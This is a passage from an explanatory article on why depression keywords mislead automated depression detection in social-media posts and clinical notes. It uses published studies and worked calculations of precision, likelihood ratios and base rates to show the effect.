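# Why the word "depression" misleads text-based depression detection: the speaker's own state, other people's, and general talk

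## What text-based depression detection tries to find, and where keywords come in

Text-based depression detection uses computer programs to find signs of depression in writing. The writing may be a person's own, such as posts on Reddit or Twitter, or a clinician's notes about a patient. Researchers want these programs for early screening, for estimating how common depressive symptoms are in a population, and for finding relevant patients in large collections of medical records.

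Many of these programs rely on depression keywords, which are words formed from "depress-", such as depressed, depression and depressing. Depressed people often use these words, but people also use them about a brother, a news story, a recession or the weather, and some people in severe distress never use them. A program that relies on them will therefore flag some texts it shouldn't and miss some it should flag. How badly it does so depends on what it has to predict and how it uses the text to predict it.

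### The condition and the questionnaire

Clinical depression is more than a low mood. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's brochure *Depression* (revised 2024), a diagnosis requires symptoms that last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. These must include either low mood or a general loss of interest and pleasure. Other symptoms include fatigue, disturbed sleep, changes in appetite, guilt, trouble concentrating and thoughts of death. The World Health Organization's overview, also titled *Depression*, describes the condition as "different from regular mood changes" and estimates that 5% of adults had it in 2019.

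The two-week requirement is hard to apply to short texts, which have little room to describe symptoms over that period. In *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter*, Mowery, Smith and colleagues (2017) collected 9,300 tweets for hand labelling, which averaged about 15 words each.

Clinicians often measure the symptoms with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Some researchers also use it to label text. It has nine items, one for each diagnostic criterion. The patient rates how often each problem has occurred over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

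Only one of the nine items, "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless", contains a depression keyword. The other eight cover loss of interest, sleep, energy, appetite, self-worth, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. A patient could answer "not at all" to the item with the keyword and still score 24, well inside the severe band. The same patient could also meet the questionnaire's rule for major depression, which requires five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest.

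The PHQ-9 is a screening tool, and a high score is not a diagnosis. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared it with interviews by mental health professionals in 580 primary care patients, of whom 41 had major depression. A cutoff of 10 identified 36 of the 41 (88%) and correctly excluded 88% of the other patients. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that a later meta-analysis with 44,503 participants found both percentages to be 85%. Kroenke and colleagues expected the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis. A program trained on PHQ-9 scores learns from labels that nobody has checked in this way.

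### Post, author, record

A program may have to decide whether a post expresses depression, whether its author is depressed, or whether a medical record documents depression. Papers tend to use "depression detection" for any of these, and the differences are easy to miss.

In the post task, the input is one text, and the label usually comes from people who have read it. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 59 new English-language datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Eighteen relied on manual annotation, mostly of single posts.

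In the author task, the input is everything available from one person. *PAT* (2026), which presents a detection method for social media, defines the task as predicting a label l from a user's posts P = {p₁, ..., pₙ}, where l is 1 for depressed and 0 for not depressed. In the three datasets used in *WPG-MoE* (2026), another author-level method, depressed users averaged 161, 173 and 690 posts. The label most often comes from a diagnosis the user states, such as "I was diagnosed with depression"; 20 of the 59 datasets in the survey are labelled this way.

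Most of what a depressed person posts is not about depression. Mowery and colleagues took 100 Twitter users who had publicly stated a depression diagnosis and labelled 1,019 tweets they posted afterwards. Of these, 761 showed no evidence of clinical depression. If the stated diagnoses are true, a detector should classify all 100 users as depressed but find no evidence of depression in about three quarters of their tweets.

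The record task is to identify what a clinician wrote down. If a doctor overlooked a patient's depression, the correct answer is no, even though the patient is depressed.

The same keyword can be strong evidence for one of these targets and weak evidence for another. The post "I was diagnosed with depression in 2016 and haven't needed treatment for years" is good evidence about the author's history, and many datasets would count the author as depressed because of it, but it is almost no evidence of present depression. The post "so depressed, the train is late AGAIN" expresses some kind of low mood but reveals almost nothing about the author's health. In a doctor's note, "Major depression, started sertraline today" almost settles whether the record documents depression.

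### How a program turns text into a decision

The oldest method is a word list. The program compares each word of the text with the list and flags the text if it finds a match, so a single word decides the result. Mowery and colleagues used a list of 110 terms to collect their tweets, among them "hopeless*", "insomnia", "tired" and "depress*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The method is also sensitive to spelling. Mowery and colleagues mention "sodepressed", typed without a space, which a search for words beginning with "depress" would miss.

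A word-count classifier replaces the fixed list with weights that it learns from labelled examples. Keyword spotting and classifiers of this kind, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, were the usual tools for short posts before large language models, as *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) recounts. Logistic regression is the easiest to follow. Each word i has a weight wᵢ, the program counts how often the word occurs (xᵢ), and it computes

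score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ..., probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

where b is a starting value. Say that b is −3, that training has given "depressed" a weight of 4.5, and that all other words have small weights. "I am depressed" might then reach a score of 1.9, a probability of 87%. "My sister is depressed" might reach 1.6, or 83%. The sister makes almost no difference, because one large weight outvotes everything around it.

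Better weights would not fully fix this, because counting words ignores their order. "I am depressed but my sister is not" and "My sister is depressed but I am not" contain the same eight words, so a classifier that counts single words must give both the same score.

A transformer can distinguish "I am depressed" from "my sister is depressed". This type of neural network, which includes BERT, represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers and revises those numbers layer by layer based on the surrounding words, so "depressed" ends up with a different representation in each sentence. Developers take a model already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled posts until a final layer outputs a probability of depression. The model can use the grammar of a post, but training doesn't require it to. If the keyword alone separates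 most of the depressed examples from the rest, the model can easily reduce its training error by relying on the keyword.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories*, tested how much such models depend on particular words. They trained classifiers to separate posts on a Reddit forum for anxiety and depression from personal stories on other forums, then deleted ten prominent topic words and their variants from the test posts. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.3%. The accuracy of MentalBERT, a version with extra training on mental health text, fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. Only MentalBERT's drop was statistically significant, so Tang and colleagues conclude that MentalBERT depends on topic words and BERT hardly does, but both drops were 0.6 points. The largest drop in the experiment was 5.3 points,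 for a support vector machine that counted single words, on a broader test set where the word "nothing" replaced the topic words.

These effects are small, but they don't prove that keywords hardly matter. The ten words were not all depression keywords (the example in the paper deletes "relationship" and "friend"), and the stories in the training set averaged 145 words, which gives a model plenty of other words to use, unlike a 15-word tweet.

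A prompted large language model may have no task-specific training. The user writes an instruction, adds the text, and reads the decision off the model's reply. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models from 2024 with an elaborate prompt of this sort. The prompt cast the model as an experienced clinician and split the job into eleven parts: whether the speaker describes their own mental state (self-reference), whether each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms is present, and a final verdict. It also included two worked examples, one of which used "depression" about someone else. The models still tended to answer "depressed" when a keyword was present and "not depressed" when it was absent. The keyword affects the whole reply, including the reasoning that leads up to the verdict,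 so this tendency can't be traced to a single weight as it could be in logistic regression.

In author-level systems, a keyword can also skew the choice of posts to analyse. Many of these systems first select the posts that look most relevant, to avoid processing 690 posts when 20 would be enough. Earlier methods chose posts that resembled the symptom descriptions in the Beck Depression Inventory, another questionnaire. *PAT* scores every post for depression and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the scorer gives higher scores to posts containing the keyword, the keyword determines which posts the second stage receives, no matter how well that stage works.

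### Counting the errors

Suppose 20 out of 100 posts express depression, and a program flags 25 posts. Fifteen of the flagged posts express depression. The other ten do not, so they are false positives. The program also misses five posts that express depression, which are false negatives.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly positive: 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of truly positive posts that the program flagged: 15 out of 20, or 75%. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". F1 combines the two into one figure,

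F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.67 here. F1 is low whenever either part is low, so a program cannot earn a good score by flagging everything or by flagging only the one post it is surest of. Plain accuracy is more forgiving. This program is right on 85 posts out of 100, but a program that flags nothing at all would be right on 80.

Precision can also be calculated for a single keyword. In an example from Mowery and colleagues, four tweets contain "sobbing" but only one describes a depressive symptom or a source of stress, so the keyword's precision is 25%.

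### When the word and the condition come apart

Crossing the presence of a keyword with the speaker's actual state gives four cases. The sentences are invented.

| | Speaker is depressed | Speaker is not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword present** | "I've been depressed since March and the tablets aren't touching it." | "My brother is depressed and I never know what to say to him." |
| **Keyword absent** | "Most days I lie there till four. I can't see what any of it is for." | "Finally fixed the bike, off to the lake on Sunday." |

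A program that flags every text that contains a keyword classifies the first and last of these sentences correctly. It wrongly flags the one about the brother, a false positive, and misses the one about lying in bed, a false negative. The sentence about lying in bed is an example of implicit expression, which conveys depressive feeling without the word. Shao and colleagues built their subtasks around these two failures.

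The false positives are of several kinds. The sentence about the brother is a third-party mention, in which the depression is real but belongs to someone other than the speaker. The speaker may be depressed too, but the sentence gives no information either way. Clinical notes contain similar mentions in the family history, where the illness is a relative's. They also contain many plain denials ("denies depression"), which a keyword search also flags.

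A general mention of depression is not about any particular person. News reports, advice columns and awareness posts belong in this category, as does the WHO overview, which a word list would flag because it repeats "depression" throughout.

Sometimes the word has another sense. Mowery and colleagues quote a tweet that reads "we're in for a new economic depression". Weather forecasts mention tropical depressions, and the search pattern "depress*" also matches "depress the clutch". These should be the easiest cases for any method that uses context, because the neighbouring words usually show which sense is meant.

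Casual self-description is harder. "This weather is depressing" is a remark about the weather and, by implication, a passing mood. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) gives a harder example: "I am depressed, I have a final exam tomorrow". The student is describing their own emotional state, so checking whose state the text describes will not filter the post out. A patient would differ from this student in how long the mood lasts and in having other symptoms, but one post seldom shows either. Human annotators also often disagree about depressed mood. Mowery and colleagues had pairs of annotators label the same tweets and measured their agreement with an F score. The pairs reached 86% to 89% on tweets with no evidence of depression but only 38% to 60% on "depressed mood", which Mowery and colleagues attributed to how seldom the symptom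 labels came up.

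## How much evidence a depression keyword gives: a worked calculation

Shao and colleagues counted how often depression keywords occur in depressed and in non-depressed tweets. If a program flagged every tweet with a keyword and no others, their percentages let us calculate how often its flags would be right. If half of the tweets it screens are depressed, about three quarters of its flags are right. If only 5% are depressed, about one in seven is right. Shao and colleagues published the percentages; the tweet counts, likelihood ratios and precision figures for their sample are calculated from their table.

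### Where the tweets came from

The tweets come from DepTweet, a dataset of 40,191 English tweets that Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) introduced in *DEPTWEET*. They searched Twitter for 88 terms, such as "exhausted", "misery" and "apathy", connected with the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. They built the list from seed terms that included "depressed", but the final list contains no depression keyword. The search returned 344,657 tweets. They dropped retweets, tweets of fewer than eight words and tweets containing an @ or a hashtag, then randomly picked 44,100 of the rest for labelling.

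At least three people labelled each tweet as non-depressed or as mildly, moderately or severely depressed, and the majority decided. These annotators, whom Shao and colleagues call experts, were crowdworkers trained by psychologists in two online sessions. Their instructions were to choose "non-depressed" for general statements about depression, casual sadness (over a favourite team's defeat, for instance) and temporary hopelessness. Agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About 19% of the tweets were labelled depressed, although all of them came from a search for symptom words.

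Shao and colleagues took 1,566 depressed and 1,566 non-depressed tweets, all with a confidence score above 0.95. Kabir and colleagues calculated this score by first giving each annotator a trustworthiness value, the share of hidden test tweets they labelled correctly. They then divided the summed values of the annotators who agreed by the sum for everyone who labelled the tweet. In their example, annotators with values of 0.90 and 0.93 agree and a third with 1.00 disagrees, so the score is 1.83 / 2.83, or 0.647. Kabir and colleagues removed anyone who fell below 0.90, so one dissenter among three always brings the score below 0.70. A score above 0.95 therefore means the annotators were unanimous.

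Three psychology professionals and three graduate students then added yes-or-no labels for self-reference and for each of the nine symptoms. They found that all 1,566 depressed tweets described the speaker's own mental state.

### The keyword as a classifier

The 3,132 tweets divide as follows, with counts rounded to whole tweets.

| | Depressed (1,566) | Non-depressed (1,566) |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword, about the speaker** | 73.2% (1,146) | 14.4% (226) |
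| **Keyword, not about the speaker** | 0% | 7.5% (117) |
| **No keyword, about the speaker** | 26.8% (420) | 58.8% (921) |
| **No keyword, not about the speaker** | 0% | 19.3% (302) |

In this table, keywords occur in 73.2% of the depressed tweets and, coincidentally, 73.2% of the non-depressed tweets are about the speaker (14.4% plus 58.8%).

A program that flags every tweet with a keyword finds 1,146 of the depressed tweets and misses 420. It also flags 343, or 21.9%, of the non-depressed tweets. Its recall is 73%, and its precision is 1,146 out of 1,489, or 77%. It classifies 76% of all the tweets correctly, while Shao and colleagues report 78% to 87% for the five language models they prompted. The keyword rule is a useful baseline because a system that can't clearly beat it has gained little from the rest of the tweet.

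### The likelihood ratio

The 77% depends on a choice that Shao and colleagues made, which was to take equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed tweets. A measure that doesn't depend on this mix is the likelihood ratio. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of a test result in people who have a disease, divided by the probability of the same result in people who don't. With tweets in place of people and the keyword as the test result,

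likelihood ratio = 73.2% / 21.9% ≈ 3.3.

A keyword is 3.3 times as common in the depressed tweets as in the others, so its likelihood ratio is 3.3. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives a rough scale for medical tests, on which a ratio between 2 and 5 means a small increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 a moderate one, and more than 10 a large and often conclusive one. On this scale, the keyword gives a small increase. For comparison, Deeks and Altman describe a study of obstructive airway disease in which 28.4% of the patients with the disease had smoked heavily for decades, against 1.4% of those without it, a ratio of about 20.

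The likelihood ratio for a missing keyword is 26.8% / 78.1%, or 0.34. Deeks and Altman count a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against a disease, so a missing keyword is weak evidence that a tweet does not express depression.

The ratio becomes a probability through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. If p is the probability that a tweet is depressed before anyone checks for a keyword, then

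odds before = p / (1 − p),
odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,
probability after = odds after / (1 + odds after).

In the balanced sample p is 0.5, so the odds are 1 before seeing the keyword and 3.3 after. The probability is then 3.3 / 4.3, or 77%, the same as the precision calculated from the counts.

### What happens when depressed tweets are rare

Now suppose that 5% of tweets are in the depressed class. The odds before seeing the keyword are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.34 gives odds of 0.176 after seeing it, which is a probability of 0.176 / 1.176, or 15%.

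The same result can be expressed in whole tweets. Out of 10,000 tweets, 500 are depressed, and 366 of those contain a keyword. Of the 9,500 that are not depressed, 2,081 also contain one. The program therefore flags 2,447 tweets and is correct for 366 of them. Most of the flags are wrong because non-depressed tweets far outnumber depressed ones, not because anything about the keyword has changed.

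Recall stays the same at any base rate because it is calculated only from the depressed tweets. The program still misses 134 of the 500 depressed tweets, or 27%.

At the 19% base rate of DepTweet as a whole, precision would be about 45%, and at 1% it would be about 3%. For half of its flags to be right at a 5% base rate, the program would need a likelihood ratio of 19. With the same recall, keywords could then occur in no more than 3.9% of non-depressed tweets. Shao and colleagues found them in 21.9%.

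The 5% is an illustration. It happens to match the World Health Organization's estimate for adults, but that is a share of people, and a depressed person's tweets are mostly about other things. *Monitoring Tweets for Depression to Detect At-risk Users* (Jamil, Inkpen and colleagues, 2017) gives a more comparable figure because it counts tweets. It labelled 8,753 tweets by 60 Canadian users and found that 5% indicated depression. The share in an ordinary feed is probably lower, because half of those users had disclosed that they were depressed and the set excluded neutral tweets.

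In a test on real tweets, the classifier that Jamil and colleagues preferred had a recall of 80% and a precision of 12%. That precision is close to the 15% calculated here but doesn't confirm it, because the classifier counted pronouns and positive and negative words as well as depression-related words.

The same arithmetic applies to better classifiers. *A Comprehensive Review of Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Major Mental and Neurological Disorders* (2021) gives the example of a system that detects 90% of people with a disorder and correctly clears 95% of those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 18. Its precision is 95% on a balanced dataset but falls to 15% when only 1% of people have the disorder.

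Prevalence also affects precision outside medicine, as shown in data where someone could check every flag. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector on three pools of stock-market data to find price jumps caused by scheduled economic announcements. In two pools, at least 82% of the candidates were real announcements, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, about 10% were real, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule.

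### Adding a perfect check for self-reference

One improvement is to check whose state the tweet describes. Suppose a program could do this without error, and flagged only tweets that contain a keyword and are about the speaker. It would still flag every depressed tweet that contains a keyword, since all depressed tweets are about the speaker. It would no longer flag the 7.5% of non-depressed tweets that contain a keyword but describe someone else or nobody in particular.

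The remaining false positives are the 14.4% that contain a keyword and are about the speaker. The likelihood ratio rises to 73.2 / 14.4, or 5.1, just inside the "moderate" band. At a 5% base rate, the program would now flag 1,734 tweets out of 10,000. The same 366 would be correct, so precision rises from 15% to 21%.

The gain is this small because 226 of the 343 misleading keyword tweets, about two thirds, are about the speaker. Shao and colleagues don't break these down further, but the DepTweet guidelines suggest that many are casual self-descriptions, like that of the student with an exam the next day, which the guidelines count as non-depressed.

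Self-reference is still necessary for a tweet in this sample to be labeled depressed, so a program that checks for it avoids some false positives. But it is far from sufficient, because most of the non-depressed tweets are also about the speaker. The symptom labels from Shao and colleagues allow the same calculation for other signals.

| What the program flags | Depressed tweets flagged | Non-depressed tweets flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 5% base rate |
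|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reference alone** | 100% | 73.2% | 1.4 | 7% |
| **Keyword alone** | 73.2% | 21.9% | 3.3 | 15% |
| **Keyword and self-reference** | 73.2% | 14.4% | 5.1 | 21% |
| **Low energy and self-reference** | 26.9% | 17.6% | 1.5 | 7% |
| **Feeling down and self-reference** | 92.1% | 9.4% | 9.8 | 34% |

Low energy barely separates the two groups, since many people who aren't depressed tweet that they are exhausted. Feeling down has much better recall and precision than the keyword, but its figures are inflated because people assigned the symptom labels, and deciding that someone "feels down" is close to deciding that the tweet shows depression. Even with those figures, two out of three flags would be wrong at a 5% base rate.

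Parikh and colleagues combine several test results by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which is accurate only when the results are independent within each group. Multiplying the ratio for the keyword by the ratio for self-reference gives 4.6, but the true combined ratio is 5.1. The product is too low because, among non-depressed tweets, those about the speaker contain a keyword less often (20%) than the rest (28%).

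The 21% may also understate what a check on the keyword itself could achieve, because Shao and colleagues labelled self-reference for whole tweets. An invented tweet such as "So relieved, my sister's depression is finally lifting" describes the speaker's own relief and contains a keyword, but the depression is the sister's. A program that worked out whose depression the keyword refers to would reject this tweet, while the check in the calculation accepts it. The published table doesn't show how many such tweets there are.

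### How far the figures carry

Random error is a minor problem. With this many tweets, the 95% confidence interval for the keyword's likelihood ratio is about 3.0 to 3.7, which gives a precision of 14% to 16% at a 5% base rate. The way the tweets were selected matters much more and may bias the figures in either direction.

Shao and colleagues kept only tweets on which all annotators agreed, about a fifth of the roughly 7,800 depressed tweets in DepTweet. Annotators had to agree on the exact severity, so a tweet that two called mild and a third called moderate was excluded, even though all three thought it was depressed. Agreement was also lower on mild and moderate tweets (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30) than on severe ones (0.45), so the sample probably over-represents clear and severe cases. Parikh and colleagues point out that medical tests detect severe disease more reliably than early disease.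 Similarly, people whose tweets are less clear-cut may use the keyword less often. The cutoff also removed non-depressed tweets that annotators disagreed about, which are likely to include casual uses of "depressed". Both effects would make the keyword look better than it is.

The original search probably had the opposite effect. In an ordinary feed, where people write about football, food and politics, a word beginning with "depress" is very unlikely to occur in 21.9% of non-depressed tweets. To use invented numbers, if the true figure were 1% and keywords occurred in 30% of depressed tweets, precision at a 5% base rate would be 61%, and the program would miss 70% of the depressed tweets. The 15% precision therefore applies better to collections already filtered for symptom words than to Twitter as a whole.

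Dropping every tweet with an @ also removed most replies. If people write about a friend's or relative's depression mainly in replies, the 7.5% figure is too low, and a self-reference check would help more than calculated.

Applying these figures to a new setting assumes that both rates stay the same, and they may not. In the stock-market data of Huang and colleagues, the detector caught 90% of the real announcements in one pool but only about two thirds in the other two. The tweets are also difficult to recheck. Because of Twitter's data-sharing rules, Kabir and colleagues could publish only ID numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to download each tweet again, if it still exists, or sign an agreement and request it.

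## What people on social media mean when they write "depression"

The tweets in DepTweet came from a search for symptom words, so they show little about how people use the word "depression" itself. Other researchers searched for that word and read the results by hand. Between a sixth and two fifths of those posts describe personal experience of depression, or two thirds under one looser definition. Many of the rest discuss depression as a general topic, in advice, advertising, news and awareness campaigns. Posts about somebody else's depression seem much rarer, making up 3% of a sample in which researchers counted them separately.

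### Depression next to five other illnesses

*Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?* (Karisani and Agichtein, 2018) introduces PHM2017 ("personal health mention"), a dataset of 7,192 English tweets found by searching Twitter for the everyday names of six conditions. The dataset excludes retweets and replies and has four categories. A self-mention reports the health of the account's owner, and an other-mention reports somebody else's. An awareness tweet names the disease but no particular person, as in a list of warning signs. A non-health tweet uses the word for something unrelated to health.

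| Condition | Tweets | Self-mention | Other-mention | Awareness | Non-health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depression** | 1,213 | 37% | 3% | 49% | 11% |
| **Cancer** | 1,242 | 3% | 18% | 62% | 17% |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | 1,256 | 1% | 17% | 80% | 2% |
| **Parkinson's disease** | 1,040 | 2% | 9% | 65% | 24% |
| **Stroke** | 1,222 | 3% | 11% | 29% | 57% |
| **Heart attack** | 1,219 | 4% | 9% | 17% | 70% |

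Depression is the only one of the six conditions that people report about themselves more often than about others, by roughly 12 to 1. For cancer, reports about others outnumber reports about oneself by 6 to 1, and for Alzheimer's disease by about 17 to 1. This is probably partly because people with advanced Alzheimer's disease rarely tweet, but their grandchildren do. Karisani and Agichtein quote one tweet that begins "My grandpa has Alzheimer's". People may also hesitate to make a friend's depression public, or may write about it mainly in replies, which both PHM2017 and DepTweet leave out.

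The shares also show that, for this search term, excluding general mentions, such as articles and campaigns, would help a program that looks for self-reference far more than excluding mentions of other people, such as a depressed brother. If the program flagged every tweet containing "depression", 37% of its flags would be right. Removing all the general mentions would raise that to about 73%, while removing all the third-party mentions would raise it to only 38%, because there are so few of them.

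The 37% figure is uncertain. A second annotator relabelled a tenth of the tweets, all from the self-mention and other-mention groups, and agreed with the original labels on 85% of them. Exaggeration is also harder to spot in tweets about depression than in tweets about heart attacks, 70% of which were labelled non-health. An annotator can be sure that someone who "almost had a heart attack" on hearing about a lettering workshop is exaggerating, but can't be as sure about someone who casually describes themselves as depressed, so some of the self-mentions may describe passing moods.

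### Why other counts come out higher or lower

Three other groups counted posts in a similar way, with different searches. For *Use of Twitter to monitor attitudes toward depression and schizophrenia*, Reavley and Pilkington (2014) collected tweets with the hashtag #depression for a week in late 2013. For *A content analysis of depression-related Tweets*, Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues (2016) read a random sample of tweets from 11 April to 4 May 2014. Mowery and colleagues list that study's search terms as "depressed" and "depression", with and without a hashtag. For *Characterizing Depression Issues on Sina Weibo*, Tian, Batterham and colleagues (2018) searched Sina Weibo, a large Chinese site similar to Twitter, for the Chinese word for depression.

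None of them used quite the same categories. The table gives the ones closest to self-reference.

| Study | Search term | Posts read | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karisani and Agichtein | "depression" | 1,213 | Report of the account owner's own health | 37% |
| Reavley and Pilkington | #depression | 5,907 | Personal experience, including as a friend or relative | 16% |
| Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues | "depressed", "depression", with or without # | 2,000 | Disclosing feelings of depression | 32% |
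| Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues | the same | the same | Symptoms, or thoughts consistent with depression | about two thirds |
| Tian and colleagues | Chinese word for depression | 1,000 | Disclosure of depression | about 39% |

The hashtag probably explains much of the low figure. People add a hashtag so that strangers will find the post, which suits a therapist advertising Skype sessions better than someone confiding in friends. Reavley and Pilkington classified 34% of the tweets as resources for people with depression, 20% as advertising, 15% as awareness promotion, 6% as news and 5% as research findings. These general mentions make up about 81% of the tweets. Around three quarters of the tweets linked to a website and about a quarter were retweets, so one announcement could be counted many times, whereas Karisani and Agichtein had removed retweets.

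People with depression also share articles about it, so their tweets on the subject don't always describe their own experience. Reavley and Pilkington used usernames and profiles to classify 35% of the 2,019 accounts behind these tweets as belonging to "consumers", meaning people with the illness. Only 16% of the tweets described personal experience, and that category also covered the experience of friends and relatives.

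A much smaller comparison from October 2020 found a similar pattern in the hashtag's use. It is one of five student projects that Bushman, Godishala and colleagues (2021) present in *Adolescent Health on Social Media and the Mentorship of Youth Investigators*. The investigator read 49 recent tweets with #depression and 53 recent posts from r/depression, a Reddit forum. Of the tweets, 53% promoted something, such as a blog, a book or a meditation seminar, and 24% mentioned at least one symptom of depression. On Reddit, 92% of the posts mentioned a symptom and none promoted anything. With so few posts the percentages are rough (the 95% interval for the 24% runs from about 15% to 38%), but the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. Bushman and colleagues suggest that anonymity encourages people to write openly on Reddit, and that moderators may remove promotional posts there.

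A hashtag can also invite people to write about themselves. Lachmar, Wittenborn and colleagues (2017), in *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, collected 3,225 original tweets with that hashtag in May 2016. They still discarded 39% of the tweets before the analysis because they were public service announcements or spam, or linked to pictures or videos. Some of those pictures may have been personal, so 39% is not the share of tweets that were irrelevant.

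A post in a depression forum doesn't necessarily describe the writer's own state. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When People with Depression Gather Online?*, coded 239 posts from a depression community on Weibo. Only 23% disclosed emotions or shared something from the writer's life. The others offered emotional support (24%) or information (23%), set out rules and warnings (24%), or started discussions (6%). Moderators had picked out these posts for members' attention, so rules and advice are over-represented. But a program that labels posts by forum would give all of them the same label.

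How researchers define their categories matters as much as where they search. Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues got 32% from one sample, and two thirds from the same sample under a looser definition that counted tweets showing symptoms or thoughts consistent with depression. Supportive or helpful tweets, their largest theme, made up 40% of the sample, which leaves only 60% for everything else. Either some supportive tweets also met the looser definition, or the two thirds is a share of the tweets left after the researchers excluded trivial mentions. The abstract's wording, "after accounting for tweets that mentioned depression trivially", fits both readings. Under either one, the two thirds should not be read as the share of writers who said they were depressed.

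Reavley and Pilkington, by contrast, retrieved 7,295 tweets and kept 5,907. Before classifying them, they excluded tweets about passing low moods, tweets about economic or tropical depressions, and tweets with too little context to classify. Tweets about personal experience made up 16% of those they kept, or 13% of all those retrieved with the hashtag.

Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues searched for both "depressed" and "depression" and found 32% self-reference, slightly less than the 37% for "depression" alone in PHM2017. Including "depressed" might be expected to raise the share, because the word describes a person, while "depression" also names a subject that people write articles about. However, the two studies used different categories, which could easily hide an effect of this size.

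The time period is the hardest cause to isolate, because none of these researchers repeated the same search in a later year. The closest comparison is between the two #depression samples. Resources and advertising made up 54% of the 2013 tweets, and promotional content made up 53% of the 2020 tweets. These categories overlap only partly and the later sample is tiny, but the figures don't suggest that the hashtag's use changed much.

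### How often the word turns up at all

Tian and colleagues collected more than 394 million posts by one million randomly chosen Weibo users, then searched them for the word for depression. It occurred in 58,897 posts, or about one in 6,700. This rate is far below the 21.9% for non-depressed tweets in the DepTweet sample. The language and platform differ, but the gap is so large that the search for symptom words probably inflated the DepTweet figure.

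Medical information was the second-largest theme in the thousand posts, at about 20%. Another 16% contained philosophical thoughts on life, and 10% sought help. A person asking for help with depression may well be depressed, so the 39% for disclosure could underestimate the share of writers who were depressed. It could also be an overestimate, since nobody assessed the writers clinically.

To separate disclosure from the other uses, Tian and colleagues labelled 5,000 posts and trained a support vector machine, which classified 86% of them correctly in cross-validation. They then ran it on all 58,897 posts, and it flagged 19,464, about a third, by 16,945 users. To reduce chance remarks, they kept only the 1,877 users with more than one flagged post. This rule probably removes many people who used the word once about a bad day. It also removes anyone who disclosed a serious depression only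 once, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the 89% of users they discarded belonged to each group.

### "I" is a poor test of self-reference

A quicker way to find self-reference would be to look for first-person pronouns. Wilson, Ali and Valstar (2014), in *Finding Information about Mental Health in Microblogging Platforms*, measured how well these track the writer's purpose by comparing 13,279 tweets containing "depression" or the abbreviation "dep" with 14,727 general tweets, all from five days in the summer of 2013. First-person singular words such as "I" made up an average of 4.5% of the words in the depression tweets and 5.9% in the general ones. This result is consistent with the hand counts. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I" more than others do, so the depression tweets should have had the higher figure if most of them came from depressed people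 describing themselves.

Wilson and colleagues then sorted 1,130 of the depression tweets by hand into eight themes, which they combined into three groups.

| Purpose of the tweet | First-person singular words | Present-tense words |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing information or a link** | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| **Disclosing one's own depression** | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| **Giving opinions or support** | 11.9% | 11.8% |

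The word "I" is much rarer in tweets that share information, so its absence helps to identify general mentions of depression. Its presence is weak evidence of whose depression the tweet describes. People who gave opinions or support used it about three times as often as people who disclosed their own depression. One supportive tweet about someone else's depression ends "I am here for you", while "Still suffering from post concert depression" describes the writer's own state but contains no pronoun. Wilson and colleagues call the present tense a much clearer indicator of self-disclosure, but their present-tense averages for disclosure and for opinions or support are almost identical.

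The concert tweet also shows how loosely researchers can apply the term "self-disclosure". Wilson and colleagues categorized it as "Having Depression", along with the tweet "My biggest depression rn [right now] is my little sister". They acknowledge that many people use "depression" informally. A coder following Reavley and Pilkington's rules would probably have excluded the concert tweet before the analysis.

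### What happens with a list of 110 words

Searching for more words can catch people who never write "depression", but it lowers precision. Mowery and colleagues used a list of 110 terms to collect 9,300 tweets, 300 for each day of March 2013. Annotators marked each tweet with any of nine depressive symptoms and twelve sources of stress, or with "no evidence of clinical depression". The last label accounted for 6,829 of 9,473 annotations, or 72%.

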